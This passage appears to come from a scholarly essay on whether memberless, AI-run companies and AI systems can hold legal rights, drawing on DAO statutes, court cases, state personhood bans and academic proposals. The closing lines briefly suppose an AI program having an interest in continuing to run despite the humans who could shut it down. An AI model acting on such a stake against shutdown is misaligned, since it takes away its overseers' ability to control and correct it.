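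Legislators have mostly accommodated DAOs by adapting legal forms that have members. Bayern reports that Vermont lets an LLC arrange its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". Wyoming's 2021 law treats a DAO as a kind of LLC. The DAO must have at least one member, though the founder does not have to be one, and smart contracts may do some of the managing. The DAO must dissolve if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year.

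Wyoming's general LLC law fills the gaps in the 2021 law and is based on the uniform act, so the argument about what happens when the last member leaves could also arise in Wyoming. The phrase "one or more members" supports Scherer's view more than Bayern's, but Bayern could argue that it states only what is needed to form a DAO.

Wyoming's 2024 law created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, which needs at least 100 members who have agreed to pursue a common nonprofit purpose, so a program could not form one on its own. The association is a legal person separate from its members, who are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. It can run a business, but it must use the profits for its purpose rather than pay dividends.

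The Marshall Islands passed a DAO law in 2022. Like Wyoming's 2021 law, it treats a DAO as an LLC with members, even when smart contracts manage it. All three laws therefore let code do work that managers would otherwise do, but none offers a form designed to have no members.

### Ooki and Lido

Many DAOs never adopt a legal form. American courts have applied older rules about groups to the people involved in them, though users may expect that without a legal form there is nobody to sue.

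The founders of bZx, a cryptocurrency trading service, transferred control of it to token holders in 2021. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, one founder said the transfer would leave the founders unable to comply if regulators asked them to. The commission sued the organization, by then called Ooki DAO, in September 2022 for offering trades that only registered firms may offer. It delivered the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

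In December 2022 Judge William Orrick ruled that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission could sue Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association under California law. He described the DAO as an association of token holders who voted on how to run the service. Several industry groups that were not parties to the case had argued against treating it this way, but nobody appeared for the DAO. It lost by default in June 2023, and the judge imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered it to shut down its website. The judgment was against the association and did not order individual token holders to pay.

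Token holders face a greater risk if a DAO is a general partnership, because partners are personally liable for its debts. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a man who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms that had bought them. Lido lets people pool cryptocurrency to earn rewards for helping to secure the Ethereum network. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria held that the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership and that three of the firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, were partners. He dismissed the claim against the fourth because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that the firm had helped run Lido.

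The judge was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, and so assumed that the plaintiff's allegations were true. The ruling does not establish that everyone who buys a token becomes a partner, and the dismissal of the fourth firm suggests that some buyers do not. But both cases make it hard to describe a typical DAO as an organization without people, because token holders who vote on its spending look quite like members, regardless of their label in the code.

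Wyoming's 2024 law might appeal to a DAO partly because the token holders of a DAO without a legal form may turn out to be partners who are liable for everything it owes. Under the law, they are openly members but are protected from that liability.

### Four meanings of "no people"

When people say an organization has no people behind it, they may mean that it has no members, no human managers, no beneficiaries, or nobody who can actually direct what it does. An organization can lack one of these and still have others. The LLC whose members are 1,000 powerless strangers has no human managers, and Elsa's foundation has managers but no members.

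Much of the publicity about AI-run companies conflates these. In 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a "non-human corporation". The law firm Trowers & Hamlins quotes him as saying that "Human shareholders may participate, but are not required". But *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Corporate lawyers interviewed for CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* likewise said that a human administrator would have to oversee operations. The bill's separate rules for DAOs would require token users to identify themselves.

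iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who thought the bill went further, and said that its original text would even let AI agents make up the board. In August the leader of the governing party's senators said that they would seek to require responsible human beings. With that amendment, a company could still have no employees and perhaps no human shareholders, but a person would have to be responsible for it.

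Whether an entity has beneficiaries depends mostly on its rules about money. One of Bayern's examples is a memberless organization that gives grants to people who produce computer-checkable mathematical proofs. It has no owners, but the mathematicians gain from it. Suppose instead that Nora's storage company makes a profit of $50,000 a year, which its agreement allows the program to spend only on more storage. Customers get the service they pay for, but nobody has a claim to the profit. In this respect the company is like Elsa's foundation after people stopped visiting the mill.

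Factual control is the hardest to check from legal documents. Suppose Nora keeps a password that lets her change the program. She is no longer a member or a manager, and the operating agreement may give her no authority, but she could make the program send next month's income to her. Anyone she lends the password to could do the same. The agreement would look identical if she had destroyed the password. A court that wants to know whether anyone controls her company should therefore ask who can change the code, who holds the keys to its accounts and who pays for the servers.

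Even if Nora destroys the password, the data centre that hosts the program can switch it off. This gives the data centre limited power over the company, like that of a landlord who can evict a shop but doesn't decide what it sells. The state can also regulate or dissolve the company, as it can any other.

| Entity | Members | Human managers | People entitled to benefit | People in factual control |
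|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personless Corporation | None | None | None | None |
| Nora's LLC if she keeps the password | None | None | None | Nora |
| Nora's LLC if she destroys it | None | None | None | None |
| Companies A and B, with no password | Each other | None | None, unless the agreements name some | None |
| Elsa's foundation for the mill | None | The board | None | The board, under state supervision |
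| Lido, as the plaintiff described it | Token holders who help run it | Token holders who help run it | Investors who share in its gains | Token holders with enough votes |

Only the Personless Corporation, Nora's LLC without a password, and the pair of companies with no named beneficiaries lack people in all four senses. The first is fictional, and the others depend on techniques that courts may not accept. The DAOs in the lawsuits had people in several of these senses, and Argentina's automated companies would have at least a responsible human.

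A company that no one controls now may still have been set up by a person. Nora chose what her program would do and wrote the agreement that makes its decisions binding. If she destroys the password, the company will keep following her instructions even when they no longer make sense. Bayern acknowledges that an agreement can become unsuited to the circumstances it governs. If customers stop wanting the kind of storage the company sells, the program may keep renting empty space until the money runs out, with no member or board to redirect it.

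## Arguing from corporations to AI entities with no members

Suppose a court accepts that Nora's storage company still exists after she withdraws. It then has to decide which rights the company has, and the company's lawyer will probably begin with the rights of ordinary corporations. Writers on AI have made this comparison for decades. It can be put as an argument:

1. Corporations hold legal rights.
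2. Corporations are not sentient.
3. Therefore something can hold legal rights without being sentient.
4. An autonomous AI entity is like a corporation in the relevant respects.
5. Therefore an autonomous AI entity may hold legal rights.

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy makes this argument about criminal law. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, quote his claim that once the law has accepted corporations, "it would be unreasonable to decide otherwise" for AI systems, which simulate human attributes much better than corporations do. But Hallevy is writing about punishment, and a reason to fine something is not necessarily a reason to give it rights. Resemblance to humans also seems the wrong test. Dana's company hardly resembled a human on its first afternoon, and legislators had other reasons for letting people create companies like it.

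### What companies without feelings can prove

The first three steps are sound if companies feel nothing, but they only answer the objection that a being must have feelings to hold a right. They give no reason to grant a right to any particular thing, since a paper clip has no feelings either.

*Tool or Colleague* (2026), an essay against legal personhood for AI, reports a typical conclusion from Samir Chopra and Laurence White that if children, ships and corporations can be legal persons, "there is nothing to prevent" the law from treating artificial agents the same way. A legalist would agree, but a legislature could also give rights to a pebble. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) separates the issues more carefully. He thinks that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

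The example of companies is also compatible with a different sentience requirement, that every right must protect someone who can feel, even if the holder of the right cannot. The company's claim against the supplier meets this requirement because Anna and Bruno can feel the loss. An AI entity with no members might not meet it. The argument therefore depends on whether such an entity is like a corporation in the relevant respects, and which respects are relevant depends on what justifies corporate rights.

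### An archive with no owner

Suppose Victor, a retired printer, has scanned a century of his county's newspapers. He forms an LLC and gives it the scans and two million dollars, which earns 3%, or $60,000, a year. Under its operating agreement, a program runs the company, which may spend money only on keeping the archive online and free for everyone. Victor withdraws from the company, destroys his password and later dies without heirs. The program pays a data centre, repairs damaged files and handles readers' corrections. About 30,000 people use the archive each year.

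This would not take very exotic technology. Ehrett (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that people can already set up AI agents to run indefinitely and manage tasks such as email or accounting.

The state then confiscates the two million dollars, adds it to its general budget and pays no compensation. The company can't pay the $4,000 it owes the data centre, so the data centre deletes the files. Assume that the program feels nothing and that the courts have accepted the company as valid.

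The company owns the money, and the program decides how to spend it, much as a director would. Ehrett points out that it is hard to hold a chatbot responsible because it is unclear whether the responsible entity would be the chatbot or the underlying model, which runs across many data centres. Registering a company avoids this problem. Victor's company would remain the same company if a better program replaced the old one, so any right to the money belongs to the company, not the software.

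Ehrett thinks corporate law offers the most straightforward path to something like AI personhood. A court could treat a chatbot's output as the speech of the company that controls it, and the company is already a legal person. He opposes this, but it would at least connect the chatbot to a business with owners, whereas the company in Victor's case has none.

### The company's claim on the formal account

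A legalist can say that the state has wronged the company. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. That clause mentions property but not persons, so a court could apply it without deciding what kind of person the company is. The state would then owe the company two million dollars, no matter who or what runs it.

Someone still has to bring the case. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, examined a similar difficulty when he asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee. Even a simple trust can end up in court, where the trustee has to judge whether to settle and whether the lawyers are wasting the trust's money. Solum suggested that a person might take over during the lawsuit. He denied that this would make the person the real trustee all along, since an AI system might manage thousands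 of trusts without ever needing that person's help. For the same reason, if Victor arranged for a lawyer to represent the company in an emergency, she would not be its hidden owner.

The legalist's answer depends on what the law happens to be. If the constitution allowed the state to confiscate the assets of companies run by programs, then on this view those companies would have no claim.

### A placeholder with nobody behind it

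On the strict proxy account, the state has wronged nobody, because the company has no members.

Solum noted that the Constitution protects corporations from having their property taken without compensation, and asked whether this supports constitutional rights for AI systems. He answered that a corporation may be only a "placeholder for the rights of natural persons". Its property ultimately belongs to its shareholders, so taking it directly injures human beings. If the state confiscates the stock of Anna and Bruno's company, they become poorer, whereas the archive has no shareholders to lose anything when the state takes its money.

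Solum concluded that corporate rights give no positive support to rights for AI systems, but he did not conclude that AI systems could never have rights. He acknowledged that the placeholder view is controversial. That view also does not fit foundations such as Elsa's, which have no shareholders.

Chesterman rejects the comparison for a related reason. Corporations are aggregations of human beings, and their decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders. An AI system is an artefact, and even the people who made it may not understand its actions. He fears that developers would hide behind an artificial person, and that suing it would be an "empty formality" if it owned nothing.

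This is a good reason not to let developers escape liability, but it does not clearly justify confiscation. Victor is not using the company to avoid liability, and the company has two million dollars. Anyone the archive defamed could collect damages from that money, unless the state had already confiscated it.

The archive's decisions can also be traced to a human being, since Victor chose the program and wrote the agreement. But the company has no living person who can explain a decision and change it. This matters a great deal for accountability but less for whose interests the company's property serves, because people can direct an organization without gaining anything from it, as the board of Elsa's foundation does.

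Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, also bases his argument on the human beings in a company. In *People and Persons*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in March 2026, he reserves "people" for human beings and uses "persons" for the entities to which the law gives rights. Like Dewey, he thinks a legal person need not have any particular nature. But he doubts that the law should extend personhood to AI, because corporations consist at least partly of living human beings, whereas AI consists of the processed residue of things people have said and made. He does not think cognitive power alone justifies protecting something as a legal person. He would make the producers and users of AI strictly liable for harm, even if they were not at fault, as the common law does with keepers of dangerous animals.

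However, Orts supports legal personhood for forests, rivers and some ancient trees, which have no human parts, because economic activity threatens biodiversity and human stewards could assert these entities' rights in court. So he cannot require every legal person to have human parts. He could require it only of things that are not natural, but he would need to explain why. If a tree can qualify because it is worth protecting and somebody can speak for it, a defender of the archive could argue that a county's only record of its newspapers qualifies for the same reasons.

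### Goals without feelings

On the own-interest account, the state may have wronged the company itself, but only if something can be good or bad for a company with no people in it.

The company seems to have the goal of keeping the archive online. If one data centre raises its prices, the program moves the files to another, and if a file becomes corrupted, it restores a copy. On the simple desire-satisfaction theory, this behaviour may be enough for the company to want the archive kept online, and the confiscation frustrates that desire. Someone who attributes desires to ordinary companies because of how they behave cannot easily deny that this one has them. Its aim is probably clearer and steadier than that of a company whose three directors disagree about a warehouse.

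In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) suggests that group agents are a kind of AI system that runs on a social organization instead of a computer. He notes that human beings make up a group agent, whereas they usually only design an AI system and put it into operation, but he does not think this difference prevents an AI system from being an agent. If moral status depended only on an agent's abilities, a company and an AI system with the same abilities would have the same status, and they would share our status if their abilities matched ours.

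List avoids this result by proposing that only something with phenomenal consciousness, or at least the potential for it, has moral significance of its own. He thinks consciousness occurs only in systems that integrate information to a high degree and have massive internal feedback, as a mammal's cortex does. In his view, existing companies and conventional computers lack these features and so have no rights for their own sake. His argument relies on integrated information theory, one of several competing theories of consciousness, though he thinks some others would support similar conclusions.

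List doubts that anyone could ever organize a company to process information like a cortex, but he does not rule out conscious AI systems with brain-like designs. Solum also left the possibility open, asking why consciousness could come from neurons but not from transistors. If they are right, some AI systems might one day have a better claim to moral rights than any company.

Even so, a conscious program would not automatically give Victor's company interests of its own. The interests would belong to the program, and they might conflict with the company's purpose, as a director's can. For example, the program might find the archive tedious and want it to close.

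Under Takahashi's weakened consciousness requirement, a company that cannot be conscious has well-being only if some part of it does. Anna and Bruno's company can meet this condition through the people in it, but Victor's cannot, because its readers are not parts of it, the data centre's staff work for another business, and the program feels nothing. On this view, confiscation cannot make Victor's company worse off, however well it pursues its goal. Someone who accepts the requirement can therefore believe that ordinary companies have interests and still reject the comparison with AI entities that have no members.

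The requirement has an odd consequence, though. Suppose the program hires Ines for $500 a month to scan fragile originals. If an employee is part of a company, the company now has a part with well-being and may be able to have well-being itself, even though its goal, its money and the way it makes decisions haven't changed. The state may then make the company worse off if it takes the money while Ines works there, but it cannot if it waits until she leaves.

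Takahashi could count only people who take part in the company's decisions. But the same sudden change would then occur if the program gave Ines a vote on which newspapers to scan next.

### The readers' loss

Whether or not the company has interests of its own, its readers lose their archive. If a legal person's rights can rest on the interests of third parties, the readers' interest in keeping the archive can justify the company's claim to its money.

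Each reader's stake may be small, since the archive spends at most $60,000 a year on 30,000 readers, or two dollars each. But Raz's conditions for a collective right allow many small interests to add up. The archive fits those conditions better than a company's money does, because one person can read a newspaper online without leaving less for anyone else. Such a right would be the readers' right to the archive, and the company's right to the two million dollars would only be a means of protecting it.

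List generalizes this kind of justification. He calls a right derivative if it is justified by other goods it promotes and not by the moral significance of its holder. For example, a university has the right to hire staff and own buildings because society needs it to have that right to do its work. He proposes that companies and AI systems should likewise receive derivative rights and legal personhood if this promotes the interests of those who matter in themselves, mainly human beings and perhaps other living creatures. In 2021 he suspected that AI systems were still too limited to qualify, but thought that more autonomous ones might.

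Solum had already called justifications of this kind easy. For example, if speech by AI systems gave people useful information, that could be a reason to protect it. He noted that if AI systems were more productive when nobody owned them, a utilitarian could argue for extending the constitutional ban on slavery to them. He set such arguments aside because he wanted to know whether an AI system could deserve rights for its own sake. He thought it would need to have ends to deserve them, and that only a self-conscious being has ends in the relevant sense.

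*Tool or Colleague* distinguishes two similar kinds of argument. In 1972, Christopher Stone proposed that trees should have standing in court because he wanted to help people put their environmental values into practice. More recent writers argue that the law should recognize AI systems because they already act as if they had intentions. The case for the archive based on its readers is like Stone's because it requires no opinion about the program's mind.

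Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, uses a test much like List's and concludes that AI should not have legal personhood at present. Under the test, which comes from the legal scholar Jessica Berg, something that is not a living human being can qualify either because it has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, or because its personhood would benefit people and society. Corporations qualify on the second ground because they let people pool capital and give those they harm someone to sue. Kalantry thinks AI qualifies on neither ground, because it has no morally relevant interests in its current form and making it a legal person would shield its developers from liability while leaving victims with a defendant that "does not independently hold or generate assets".

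Victor's company has assets, so this part of Kalantry's argument doesn't apply to it. She also considers AI systems that have their own money, and objects that developers might not give them enough. This objection is serious for a company that runs a fleet of driverless lorries and has $10,000 in the bank, but much less serious for an archive, where the most likely harm is libel or breach of copyright. Her test could therefore support rights for some AI-run entities but not others.

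### Protection under the German tests

If German law allowed companies like Victor's and he had set one up in Hamburg, the two tests for fundamental rights would give different answers. The penetration test requires free individuals behind the legal person. Victor might have counted as one, but he is dead. The readers have something to lose, as the pensioners of the Westphalian insurer did, but they did not form the company and do not act through it. Under this test, then, the company could not claim the constitutional right to property.

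The danger test favours the company, because the state can seize its money as it could a private citizen's, and the company has no public powers to resist with. A company can also plainly own property. A judge who protects a foundation on this basis would need another reason to refuse Victor's company.

One such reason might be that the company is not clearly domestic. German courts look at where the management makes its decisions, but the program making them might run in Frankfurt one day and Dublin the next, depending on which data centre has spare capacity. The court would probably have to use a more stable test, such as the location of the company's registered office.

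### If a state library takes over

The accounts also differ about a milder confiscation. Suppose the state takes the two million dollars but pays the data centre, moves the files to a state library and keeps them free for everyone. Readers notice no change.

| Account or test | Whom the state wrongs if the archive disappears | Whom it wrongs if the library keeps it online |
|---|---|---|
| Formal account, under a constitution that protects the company's property | The company | The company |
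| Strict proxy account | Nobody | Nobody |
| Own-interest account, if goals are enough for interests | The company | The company, if its goal is to run the archive itself |
| Own-interest account with the weakened consciousness requirement | Nobody | Nobody |
| Third-party ground | The readers, whose interests justify the company's claim | Probably nobody |
| Penetration | Nobody | Nobody |
| Danger test | The company | The company |

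A supporter of the third-party ground could still object to the library's takeover because it might discourage others from funding archives. But that objection supports a general rule against confiscation, which would protect future founders more than this archive's readers.

On the own-interest account, the answer depends on the company's goal. If the goal was for people to be able to read the newspapers, the library has achieved it, but if it was for the company to run the archive itself, the takeover has defeated it. Victor's agreement may not specify which he meant, and if he never thought about it, the program's behaviour may not show which goal the company had either.

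### Turning the argument around

Many people will feel that Victor's company has no claim of its own, even if its readers have a grievance. Someone who is confident of this can use it against corporate rights:

1. Victor's company has no claim to its money, because it has no members whom the claim would protect.
2. The only relevant difference between an ordinary company and Victor's is that the ordinary company has members.
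3. Therefore an ordinary company has a claim only so far as the claim protects its members.
4. Therefore corporate rights that go further than this have no justification.

*Tool or Colleague* reports that Carla Reyes holds a related view. She expects the law on AI personhood and the law on corporate personhood to change together. If the reverse argument is sound, Anna and Bruno's company would keep its claim against the supplier. But a listed bank would find it hard to defend its political speech, a company could not recover damages for harm that never reaches its shareholders, and a foundation would have no claims at all.

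Ehrett thinks rights such as free speech originally belonged to human beings because of their nature, and that American courts went wrong by extending them so widely to business corporations. He regards AI systems as tools, to which the ordinary rules on defective products should apply. In the long run, he wants courts to bring free-speech law back into line with the special position of human beings, which would reduce corporations' rights and rule out rights for machines.

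Defenders of wider corporate rights can answer in several ways. A legalist will reject the opening claim about Victor's company, because a legal right can exist without being based on anyone's interest. This reply defends every legal right companies now have, but it does not show that they should keep those rights.

One can also defend corporate rights by their benefits to outsiders. Voters may learn something from a bank's advertisement, and patients may depend on a hospital foundation. This defense supports many corporate rights, but the readers of the archive are outsiders too. Anyone who justifies a foundation's property rights by the good it does for outsiders therefore has to accept that Victor's company could have a claim on the same basis, and give up the conviction that it has none.

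Someone who wants to keep both that conviction and the view that ordinary companies have interests can appeal to the weakened consciousness requirement. A company with people in it might then have interests beyond those of its members, while Victor's company has none. But merely hiring Ines would then be enough, or nearly enough, to give his company such interests.

A better answer is that an ordinary company, unlike Victor's, has directors who can explain what it is doing and change course when circumstances change. Elsa's foundation has no members, but its board would notice if the mill burned down, and a state authority supervises the board. Victor's program might keep paying to store files that nobody could open anymore. A legislator could therefore give rights to foundations and refuse them to memberless companies run by programs, without assuming that only members' interests count.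 This answer is close to Chesterman's concern about accountability. It is a good reason to require human supervision of such companies, or to refuse to register them, but a weaker reason to confiscate the money of one that is working well.

The reverse argument works best against people who dismiss Victor's company only because it has no members or its program feels nothing. Elsa's foundation has no members either, and it feels no more than the program does. Nobody visits her mill, while 30,000 people a year read Victor's newspapers, so his company has the stronger claim if benefit to people is what counts. Anyone who prefers the foundation has to point to its board and the authority that supervises it. Victor could have removed much of that difference by appointing one person to check the program every year, with the power to correct it.

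## Proposals and laws on legal personality for AI systems

In 2022 Idaho became the first American state to rule out legal personhood for AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. The same statute preserves the status of corporations and other entities that state law already recognized as legal persons. If Victor had set up his archive in Idaho, the program could not have become a legal person, though his company probably could. Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Some scholars have been open to legal personhood for AI, as was the European Parliament for a time.

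### Idaho and Utah

The first draft of the Idaho bill denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects" and did not mention companies. Read literally, it could have excluded human beings, who are animals, and companies, which are arguably inanimate objects. According to Liebman's history of both statutes, the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, returned to the committee within a week with a new version that added the word "nonhuman" and the protection for corporations.

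Nichols told the committee that an orangutan had kept her personhood when she moved from Argentina to Florida, but an Argentine appeal court had set aside the ruling on the orangutan's personhood. Nichols also said that robots at a planned Texas brothel were about to get workers' rights, but Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this. According to Nichols, the farming industry had brought the issue to her because it was worried about rights for animals. AI seems to have been a minor part of the bill.

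Nichols's main argument was that giving animals and machines personhood would make their rights equal to those of humans and so devalue human rights. This treats personhood as a mark of worth. Senator Michelle Stennett asked how that fitted with corporate personhood, and Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect corporations. She could have said that corporate personhood is a device that serves people and implies nothing about a company's worth, but then she would have had to explain why the law should never use the same device for AI.

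Utah's statute bars courts, agencies and the legislature from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI and ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of either an individual or "a person other than an individual", so a Utah court may not treat an AI system as a human being or a company. The sponsor, Walt Brooks, said the bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", but the statute's definition also includes persons who are not human.

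Liebman finds that the statutes conflict with Kurki's bundle theory as well as the orthodox theory. The bundle theory would require them to say how many rights a thing may hold before it becomes a person, and they do not. Liebman asks, for example, whether a city could tax an AI system as long as it gave the system no rights. The answer is unclear because Utah's definition mentions obligations as well as rights. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged the Utah statute in January 2025, but a trial court dismissed the case that May as unsuitable for a court to decide.

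Neither statute says that AI systems lack interests. A legislator could believe that an AI system suffers and still vote for either one, just as both states protect animals from cruelty but deny them legal personhood.

A 2023 North Dakota bill applied the principle that only human beings can be persons more consistently. As introduced, it denied personhood, and "any right personhood entails", to corporations and governmental entities as well as to AI and animals. Taken literally, it would have disrupted ordinary commerce, since a company could not have sued over an unpaid invoice. Legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws. Surveys that list North Dakota alongside Idaho and Utah, such as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, therefore overstate what North Dakota enacted.

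### A ban on AI and a company run by AI

Linda Halsey argues in *Why Idaho Should Revisit Its Prohibition of Personhood for AI* (2024) that the Idaho ban conflicts with corporate personhood when AI runs the corporation. Suppose Nora forms her storage company in Idaho. The statute protects the company's legal status, so it can own servers and sue customers. Because the program makes all the company's decisions, it can buy, sell and litigate through the company without being a person itself. A court could prevent this by holding that recognizing such a company grants personhood to AI, but it would then have to explain why the clause that protects companies does not apply. Halsey concludes that Idaho should repeal the ban.

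A legalist may deny any contradiction, since a director's decisions also count as the company's and nobody infers that the director and the company are the same person. Still, a ban achieves little of what its supporters wanted if it leaves the program with nearly all the practical powers of a person.

Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, explains that the managers of an American corporation must be human beings, but other kinds of firm may have a legal person as manager. He proposes letting AI systems manage private firms of these other kinds, which would require making the systems legal persons first. Idaho's statute rules this out, but it does not rule out Bayern's technique, in which the operating agreement attributes the program's output to the company without appointing the program to any position. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* also points out that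 the bans leave open whether something that is not a person can run a corporation.

An Ohio bill, HB 469, would forbid AI systems to own property or serve as a company's officer, director or manager, according to *The Personhood Predicament*, a June 2026 podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A judge would still have to decide whether a program that holds no office but makes all of a company's decisions counts as a manager.

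### Declaring that AI feels nothing

In April 2026, Tennessee joined Idaho and Utah in excluding AI from legal personhood. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* gives the sponsors' reasons, which included companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and a candidate in Wyoming who had tried to run an AI system for office. The sponsors wanted the law to state that machines were neither "persons" nor "life". According to FastDemocracy's summary, *HB 849*, the enacted version only excludes AI, software, hardware and any type of machine from the word "person" in Tennessee's code, which determines how to read other statutes without making a claim about what machines are like.

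The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient", and Missouri legislators considered an "AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act". These bills imply that sentience is relevant to legal personhood, since otherwise there would be no reason to deny that AI systems are sentient. But both states recognize companies as legal persons, and companies are not sentient either.

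The Ohio sponsor gave a different reason, that human beings bear God's image. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that this was his answer when someone asked how he knew that AI would never have inner experience. Kalantry, in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, traces the bans to the related idea that personhood depends on being genetically human. Legislators who had declared embryos persons on that ground then denied personhood to AI. She observes that this idea cannot explain why corporations are persons.

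Oklahoma Representative Cody Maynard told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He also argued, in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), that his bill would stop people from using AI to avoid accountability. The first argument is about what AI is, while the second would apply even if AI had feelings. The House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after 21 April. By June, Maynard was talking about reviving some of his ideas in new versions, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

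Many of the bills were not mainly about AI. Three months after voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, a state representative introduced a bill against what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". AI was one of eleven categories in the bill's list, which Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all copied from Utah.

Rost objects that none of these measures has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He contrasts the measures with Britain's approach, where a standing committee advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops. He probably exaggerates when he writes that such laws close the question permanently, since a later legislature can repeal them. But repeal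 would need enough votes, and until then a court convinced that an AI system could suffer would have no power to recognize it as a person.

### Electronic persons

The European Parliament raised the possibility of legal personality for robots in a resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with the harm that robots cause, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. The proposal was about compensating victims and did not depend on robots having interests.

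More than 150 experts in robotics, law and related fields objected in an open letter the following year. They argued that legal personality modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, including a right to dignity. They also said that personality modelled on companies would not work, because a company depends on human beings to represent and direct it. The second objection applies to Nora's company after she has left, but it is less convincing for an ordinary warehouse robot, whose owner could appoint someone to represent it.

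The European Commission never proposed legal personality for AI systems. In 2019 an expert group it set up concluded that legal personality was unnecessary because the law could attribute any harm to existing persons. The European Parliament changed its position in October 2020, when it recommended a liability regime based on the principle that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

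### Fictional persons and legal identity

The open letter rejected both the human model and the corporate model. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2026), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, compare the same two models with the current treatment of AI systems as objects and reach a different conclusion. They ask which option would keep the law most coherent in the long run, meaning that its rules and decisions fit together without contradictions or arbitrary exceptions.

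On their account, corporations are "fictional" persons in the sense that they are made, not that they are unreal. The law creates them to organize relations between people who already exist, and it can abolish them. Human beings are "non-fictional" persons. They exist whether or not the law recognizes them, and their rights rest on facts about their nature, such as their dignity.

One argument uses rivers to distinguish an AI system from a legal person created for it. On this view, when a legislature makes a river a person, the new person is really an organization of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river. The legislature could dissolve that organization, and the river would keep flowing. Similarly, a fictional person that a state created for an AI system would not be the AI system itself.

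They call the recognition of a non-fictional person "legal identity", the United Nations' term for the status people normally get when the authorities register their birth.

| Option | What the law does | Rights | The authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Treats the AI system as a thing | None | Adequate for the systems of 2025, but perhaps untenable for very humanoid ones |
| Fictional person | Creates a legal person associated with the system | Rights the state can restrict, such as making contracts and suing on the system's behalf | Solves some problems, creates others and would not last |
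| Legal identity | Recognizes the system itself | Rights the state may not set aside, such as life, due process and freedom from slavery | Perhaps the best option for some advanced systems |

They think mixtures of these options would probably fail. The last two options are only for advanced systems that are "suitably individuated", meaning one can tell where one system ends and another begins. This condition may be hard to meet. The UN's definition of legal identity refers to a date of birth and a death certificate that closes the record. If an engineer copies a program onto a thousand servers, it is unclear whether a registrar should issue one certificate or a thousand.

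Alexander and colleagues expect pressure on the law to come partly from people's attachment to companion robots. Owners may want to marry them, free them or leave them money, and the law does not let anyone do this with an object. This pressure may be weaker than they think. People are also attached to their dogs, and Utah lets them set up a trust for a pet's care without making the pet a person.

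The appeal to coherence also fits awkwardly with their own distinction. If natural persons have rights because of their nature, an AI system should get legal identity only if it has a similar nature. A humanoid robot that feels nothing might cause many legal puzzles, but that would not give it dignity. The law would arguably even be less coherent if it gave some non-fictional persons rights because of their nature and others because judges found the alternatives confusing.

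Their account of fictional persons is close to the proxy account, since it describes them as relations between human beings. It is therefore somewhat hard to apply to Elsa's foundation and harder to apply to Victor's company, which organizes no living group of people. Still, the distinction clarifies what the example of corporations implies for AI systems. A state that can make a company a person can presumably also create a legal person to hold money for an AI system, but it does not follow that the system itself has a right to life.

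### An AI company under a human holding company

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, prefers the corporate model. He wants to fill what philosophers call responsibility gaps, in which an AI system's act has serious consequences but nobody can clearly attribute it to a person. One of his examples is an accident caused by a driverless car, where the manufacturer did not program the particular decision, the operator was not in control, and the car has no legal capacity. He also mentions what researchers at Google DeepMind call an "orphan AI", whose owner has disappeared.

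Under his proposal, the AI system acts through an operating company with a narrow purpose, such as translating contracts. That company can own assets, sign agreements and answer in court. A holding company under human control sits above it and bears the ultimate liability. The arrangement is reversible. A pilot using limited companies under the law of EU states is in preparation.

Brensing separates legal agency from moral status and says he makes no claims in his framework about whether AI systems have interests. To this extent he is a legalist who justifies legal personhood by its benefits to outsiders. But he also gives a precautionary argument that future systems might be capable of experience and that people should then cooperate with them fairly. The framework would protect such systems poorly, because the people who controlled the holding company could shut down an operating company's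 program even if it had an interest in continuing to run.

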